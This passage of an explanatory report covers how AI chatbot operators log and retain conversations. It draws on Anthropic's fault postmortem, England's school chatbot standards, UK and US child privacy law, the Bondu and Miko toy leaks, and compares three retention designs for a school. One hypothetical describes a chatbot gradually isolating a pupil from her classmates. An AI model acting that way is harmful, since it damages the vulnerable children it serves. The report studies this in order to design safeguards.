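| A wrong setting corrupted the output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, or obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| A software change exposed a hidden compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | Claude sometimes couldn't choose the most likely next word | 4 to 12 September |

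The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code while the fault lasted had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server, so some users had a much worse experience than others.

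Anthropic's privacy controls limit when engineers can look at users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't reported. Anthropic says these limits kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed in order to identify or reproduce faults.

The report also gives other causes for the delay. Anthropic's tests didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints seemed to contradict each other. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's change in traffic. The report doesn't estimate how much each cause contributed to the delay, so we can't attribute all of it to privacy.

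Engineers could have detected some of these problems without reading messages. A record of which server handled each request would have shown which requests were misdirected, and software could have counted unexpected Thai characters in English replies. Access to the text would probably have helped most with the third fault, where the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. An operator can therefore reduce how much strict privacy rules hinder debugging by storing technical details separately from the conversation and giving engineers easier access to those details.

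A developer can also ask users for permission to review their conversations. Anthropic encourages people to report bad answers through a command in Claude Code or the thumbs-down button, and its engineers can examine reported exchanges more easily than unreported ones. Relying on reports respects the user's choice but misses the many failures that users don't notice.

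## Logging children's conversations

An adult who doesn't want a company to store her conversation can use a temporary chat or a different service, but a pupil usually has to use the chatbot her school has chosen, with settings she can't change. She may also need someone to review her conversations more than an adult would, because she is less able to tell when a reply is wrong.

### How children differ from adult users

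Children can reveal more to a chatbot than they realise. *LLMs and Childhood Safety* (Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) describes children who confide in chatbots about health problems and family conflicts because they think it is safe. It reviews other research and doesn't measure how common this is. Yeo found that pupils in Singapore often used demeaning or intimidating language towards their school chatbot, and suggests that the apparent privacy of the conversation may have encouraged them. But the national learning platform was logging what they wrote.

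Young children can't give meaningful consent to a record they don't understand. Teenagers may understand it, but their agreement means little if their whole class has to use the chatbot.

A child may be afraid of the adults who can read the log. Axios' *Senator presses AI toy company on child data privacy* (2026) reports that the American company Bondu makes an AI toy for children aged three to nine and lets parents check their children's conversations with it. If a child tells the toy that her father hits her, he may read the conversation. Sending alerts to the school instead avoids this problem, unless the child is complaining about a member of staff.

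Finally, the record can outlast childhood. US Senator Hassan (2026) wrote to Bondu that identity thieves target children, who may not discover the theft until they are adults. She asked whether adults who had used the toy as children could have their data deleted. Jiao and colleagues report that some parents fear stored emotional data could affect university admissions or job applications, though this has not been documented.

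### What England expects of school chatbots

The Department for Education updated its product safety standards, *Generative AI*, on 19 January 2026. They are guidance for developers and suppliers, and schools can use them to decide what to buy. For a chatbot that pupils use, they include these expectations:

| The product should | What this means for the school chatbot |
|---|---|
| Record prompts and responses | The log includes the remark about next term and the reply that ignored it |
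| Alert staff to harmful content and possible safeguarding issues | The school must enter the safeguarding lead's contact details before it can activate the chatbot |
| Detect distress | Software looks for mentions of self-harm, phrases such as "no one will help", sudden increases in night-time use and repeated refusals to end a session |
| Report on each pupil's use | Teachers learn how long she used it, how often she asked it to do her work and how personal her messages were |
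| Store only the minimum needed for monitoring and safeguarding | The operator has to justify how long it keeps her words |
| Restrict access and use the information for nothing else | A teacher can't search the log out of curiosity |

The first four expectations require the operator to collect a lot of information about each pupil, while the last two limit what the operator can keep and how it can use that information. The standards don't set a retention period, so each operator has to decide what counts as the minimum.

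Some signs of distress, such as a sudden increase in night-time use, are visible only over time. To detect that increase, the software has to compare this week with earlier ones. It needs only the times of the messages, so the operator could keep those for a whole term and delete the text much sooner. The times are still private information, since they can show that a pupil was awake at three in the morning.

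Each sign is weak evidence by itself. The standards suggest a tiered response, from pointing the pupil to support pages to alerting the safeguarding lead.

The reports teachers receive on how personal a pupil's messages are should not directly reveal what she wrote. This gives pupils some confidentiality, but a teacher who sees only that a pupil shares a lot of personal information can't tell whether the pupil is writing about her dog or her stepfather. The product should therefore report worrying patterns or repeated disclosures to the safeguarding lead, who can investigate.

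### Using pupils' logs to repair the chatbot

The standards limit the use of logs in three ways. The operator can use information it collects to monitor pupils' emotional and social development only for monitoring and safeguarding. It must confirm that it has a lawful basis before using personal data for commercial purposes, including training a model. It also needs the copyright owner's permission, or a parent's if the pupil is under 18, to use pupils' own work commercially, which explicitly includes training a model and improving a product.

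But the standards also expect developers to update filters when new kinds of harmful content appear, fix bugs regularly and resolve safety complaints quickly. That would be difficult if an operator's engineers could never learn from a logged failure. It is unclear whether a safety repair counts as safeguarding, commercial product improvement, or both. The Department for Education is still working with the University of Oxford to collect examples of what the standards mean in practice, according to AIEOU's *Call for Submissions*.

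The most plausible reading depends on what the engineers want to do.

| Use of the log | Likely position under the standards |
|---|---|
| The safeguarding lead reads the remark about next term | Allowed, because this is what the log is for |
| Engineers rerun that exchange to learn why the chatbot ignored the remark | Defensible if the operator has told users that it makes safety repairs this way |
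| Engineers ask the chatbot when Vesuvius erupted, after a reviewer reports a wrong date | Allowed, because they don't need the pupil's words |
| Staff use pupils' essays to improve the chatbot's feedback on writing | Requires permission, from a parent if the pupil is under 18 |
| The operator trains a model on the log | Requires a lawful basis, and permission for pupils' own work |

The second case is the hardest because the exchange includes a paragraph the pupil wrote for her history homework, while the engineers care only about the remark after it. They could replace the paragraph with one they wrote themselves and check whether the chatbot still ignores the remark. If it does, they can delete the original and keep the new version as a permanent test, along with the 40 variations they wrote earlier.

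Rewriting a conversation works less well when the failure builds up gradually. If engineers paraphrase a long conversation in which the chatbot isolated a pupil from her classmates, they may remove the detail that caused the problem. They would then have to work with the real conversation for longer, preferably with a named person's approval and a date for deleting it.

An operator that buys its model from another company may want to report the failure by sending that company the exchange, which would mean sharing a child's personal data. Sending a rewritten example instead also avoids this problem.

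### Data protection law in the UK

British data protection law applies to the chatbot whether or not it meets the school standards. Under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before high-risk processing, setting out what it will do with people's data, what could go wrong and how it will reduce the risk. According to *Generative AI*, monitoring for harmful content could require such an assessment, and the standards call for one during development and throughout the product's life in any case. The school chatbot's assessment would have to explain, for example, why staff need a year of logs rather than a month.

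The Children's Code, published by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, requires online services to tell children clearly if they are being monitored. It also recommends testing whether children understand how a service uses their data. A long privacy policy would probably fail that test with most 14-year-olds. A sentence above the text box would work better, such as "Adults at school may read what you write here, especially if you might be in danger."

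In the UK, children can consent to an online service's use of their data from the age of 13, but a school chatbot might not rely on consent. *Generative AI* reports the ICO's current position that the lawful basis for generative AI products used by children is likely to be "legitimate interest". This basis lets an organisation use data without asking permission, but the organisation has to weigh its reasons for doing so against the child's interests. This suits safeguarding better than consent does, because a pupil in danger might refuse or withdraw consent. However, pupils then depend on the operator to weigh their interests fairly.

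### Data protection law in the United States

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires websites and apps to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces the law. Amendments to the FTC's COPPA rule became enforceable on 22 April 2026, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026).

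The FTC's amended *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) prohibits companies from keeping children's personal information indefinitely and requires them to delete it once they no longer reasonably need it for the purposes they collected it for. Companies must also publish a written policy that gives those purposes, the business need for keeping the information and the timeframe for deletion. The FTC expects writing the policy to take about ten hours. Before agreeing to let a child use a chatbot, a parent can use the policy to check how long the company keeps conversations.

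Several industry groups asked for exceptions to the ban on indefinite retention, including for work on a service's safety and age-appropriateness. An operator that wants to review logs for failures would do best to name this purpose from the start and set an end date for keeping them. Citing safety in general would not be enough, because safety work is ongoing and so sets no limit on retention.

The FTC's commentary on the COPPA rule includes a consent requirement for training AI on children's data, according to Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025).

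The law leaves two large gaps for a product like the school chatbot. The FTC postponed its planned changes on educational technology, so the amendments don't clarify when a school can authorise data collection in place of parents. COPPA also wouldn't protect the 14-year-old in the running example. A bill known as COPPA 2.0 would extend similar protections to everyone under 17. The Senate passed it unanimously in March 2026, but Loeb & Loeb report that it has stalled in the House and that bills on children's use of chatbots have made no significant progress.

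The FTC had already acted against long retention under the old rule. In 2023 it alleged in complaints against Amazon, Microsoft and the education platform Edmodo that they had kept children's information indefinitely. In September 2025 the robot-toy company Apitor settled allegations that it had let another company collect children's locations without parental consent. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the settlement required Apitor to delete the data and suspended its $500,000 penalty. The same month, the FTC opened an inquiry into how companion chatbots affect children and teenagers, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins (2025). Neither the settlement nor the inquiry shows how the FTC would judge a chatbot operator that keeps logs for safety review, because the Apitor case concerned locations rather than conversations and an inquiry doesn't mean that a company has broken the law.

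### Leaks from AI toys

On 10 January 2026, two security researchers, Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis, found that anyone with a Google account could log in to Bondu's internal administration site. Margolis found the site's address about 30 minutes into his search, according to Thacker's *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* (2026). The site exposed more than 50,000 transcripts, according to Hassan's letter. It also showed children's names and birth dates, the names of family members, and the goals parents had set for their child. A separate fault let the researchers retrieve any child's profile by guessing its ID number.

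Bondu took the site offline ten minutes after Margolis sent his report to the chief executive and fixed the faults by the next day. According to the company's own investigation, its access records showed no unauthorised visitors except the researchers. Hassan asked what that conclusion was based on.

The leak exposed so much partly because the site held a transcript of every conversation. Thacker writes that Bondu automatically deleted audio recordings after a set period. If it had also deleted transcripts after 30 days, a visitor would have found only the last month's conversations. The toy did receive previous conversations as context for its replies, but Bondu could perhaps have kept a short list of facts, such as a favourite animal, instead of the full text.

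Too many employees also had access to the conversations. Bondu's website promised that only authorised core staff who needed personal data could see it, but Thacker reports that the whole team could, because they shared customer support work. A thief who tricked any one of them could have read the conversations without finding a fault in the software.

A second toy company, Miko, left a different kind of record open to the public. Staff for Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn examined the internet traffic of a Miko 3 robot and found what appeared to be all of its spoken replies to children. The replies covered thousands or tens of thousands of conversations going back to December 2025, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*. Miko removed the data after receiving the senators' letter,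 which the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn (2026) dates to 11 February.

The exposed data contained only the toy's side of the conversations, but the replies often included names and details of what had been discussed. An operator therefore can't protect children by deleting only their messages. If a chatbot answers, "I'm sorry your mum is back in hospital, Ella", the reply alone reveals the pupil's name and her mother's return to hospital.

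The two cases show that a serious leak requires no sophisticated attack, so an operator should assume that strangers may one day read whatever it keeps. How often such leaks happen can't be determined from these cases.

### What parents and teenagers should see

Driscoll, Chen and colleagues interviewed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 for *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026). They showed the parents 12 invented exchanges between a child and a chatbot, such as one in which a child asks to climb on the roof to see the stars better. They asked whether each exchange was concerning and how the parents would want to be informed.

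Most of the parents wanted an immediate alert, such as a text message, when their child raised a sensitive or worrying topic. They differed on how involved to be and how much of the conversation to see, and they wanted controls that could change with the child's age. Most also worried that replies would miss the underlying meaning of a child's request, as the school chatbot's reply to the remark about next term did.

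These wishes come from a small group of parents reacting to hypothetical exchanges. Each example was a single message and reply, so the parents didn't have to decide whether to read weeks of their own child's conversations. The researchers didn't interview the children. A teenager might accept an alert about suicide but object to her parents reading what she wrote about a boyfriend. Her parents might agree with her, or they might want to read everything once they had received an alert.

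Parents' wishes can also conflict with what protects the child. Driscoll and colleagues cite earlier research finding that relying too much on restrictions can leave children worse at managing online risks themselves. Yeo warns that pupils who feel scrutinised may hesitate to write honestly. An alert that gives parents the topic and urgency but not the text would be a reasonable compromise for most teenagers. If the conversation suggests danger at home, the alert should go only to the safeguarding lead.

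An American operator can't offer younger children the same confidentiality. Under COPPA, parents can ask to review the personal information a service has collected from a child under 13. The operator should therefore not tell a ten-year-old that her conversations are secret from her parents.

### The arguments over a full log

The best argument for keeping every exchange is that staff often don't know what to look for until later. When the school's staff searched the old logs for ignored hints of distress, they found three pupils who might still need help. Nobody could have found them if the operator had kept only flagged exchanges, and the pupils were unlikely to complain that a spelling check had missed their remarks.

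A full log can also preserve evidence that an adult would prefer to destroy. Hassan asked Bondu how long it kept transcripts and why, and whether it checked conversations for evidence of a crime before a parent deleted them. A company that keeps very little has less to leak but may lose a child's only record of abuse. Checking everything before deletion requires staff or software to read conversations that the family wants removed.

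Opponents of full logging can reply that the school's staff read only about 0.5% of the log. The rest could still be stolen or misused, and the children who wrote it had no real choice about those risks.

Monitoring may also discourage the disclosures it is meant to detect. In the earlier example, 20 pupils a month would hint at a crisis to the chatbot, but five hold back because staff may read their messages. At the school's usual rates, and if staff read every self-harm flag, about seven of the remaining 15 would come to an adult's attention (15 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9). Without monitoring, all 20 would write, but only the chatbot would respond. Whether monitoring is better depends on how well the chatbot responds and on whether the five who held back would talk to someone else.

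An operator can send alerts without keeping a full log. The tagger can examine each exchange as it arrives, forward the ones it flags and discard the rest. The main benefit of a longer log is that staff can search it for what the tagger missed. Such a search is most valuable soon after the exchange, when a pupil in crisis may still be in danger, but it can still help months later if the pupil has an eating disorder or is being abused.

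### Three retention designs for the school

The school's operator could keep everything for a year, everything for 30 days and flagged exchanges for a year, or only flagged exchanges for a year. The table shows what each design would hold at the end of the first year. The third row assumes that the chatbot ignores 20 hints of distress a month and that staff discover this after four months. As before, 90% of exchanges enter the log and the tagger flags 30% of omissions.

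| | Everything for a year | Everything for 30 days, flags for a year | Only flags, for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges stored | 2,160,000 | 201,000 | 23,000 |
| Failures among them | 2,160 | 1,368 | 1,296 |
| Ignored hints still on record, out of 80 | 72 | 34 | 22 |

The second design stores less than a tenth as many exchanges as the first but nearly two-thirds as many failures. Its main drawback is that it loses more than half of the ignored hints that a year-long log would contain (third row).

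The designs also differ in the kinds of failure that staff can still find.

| Failure | Everything for a year | Everything for 30 days, flags for a year | Only flags, for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insult flagged six months ago | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A hint the tagger missed last week | Yes | Yes | No |
| A hint the tagger missed four months ago | Yes | No | No |
| A decline over a term, with no single message flagged | Yes | Only the last 30 days of it | No |
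| A chatbot gradually isolating a pupil, flagged at the last message | Yes | Yes, if staff save the conversation in time | Only if the system saves the earlier messages with the flag |
| A failure that never entered the log | No | No | No |

Keeping only flags would leave staff with no unflagged exchanges to sample, so they couldn't estimate the tagger's recall. The design also fits poorly with the English standards, under which the product should record prompts and responses.

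Keeping only flagged exchanges may not save much storage either. Yeo found that teachers need to see the complete interaction to judge a message. If each flagged exchange is stored with its full eight-exchange conversation, the total kept over a year could grow from 23,000 exchanges to 183,000, about as many as a full 30-day log holds.

A year-long log is harder to justify as the minimum necessary. Staff can measure how often the chatbot fails without one, by reading a random sample each month, recording their judgements and letting the text expire. After eight months they would have read the 7,400 unflagged exchanges in the earlier calculation, without holding more than 30 days of ordinary conversations at any time.

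The second design is therefore the best starting point for the school, with some changes. When staff discover a serious failure, they should be able to pause deletion while they search for other pupils it affected. The operator could also keep message times for a whole term, so the software can still detect a change in a pupil's habits.

The 30-day limit also has to fit the school calendar. English schools close for about six weeks in summer. If a pupil wrote a worrying message on the first day of the holiday and the tagger missed it, the system would delete the message about 12 days before staff returned. The school would need someone to review the log over the summer, or a longer limit for those weeks.

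The operator also shouldn't keep every flag for a year. About 94% of the school's flags are false alarms, which comes to about 21,600 exchanges a year. Once a reader has dismissed a flag and a colleague has had the chance to check a sample of the dismissals, the exchange can go back to the ordinary 30-day limit. Otherwise a pupil who wrote in October about Juliet's death could still have a self-harm flag on her record the following summer.
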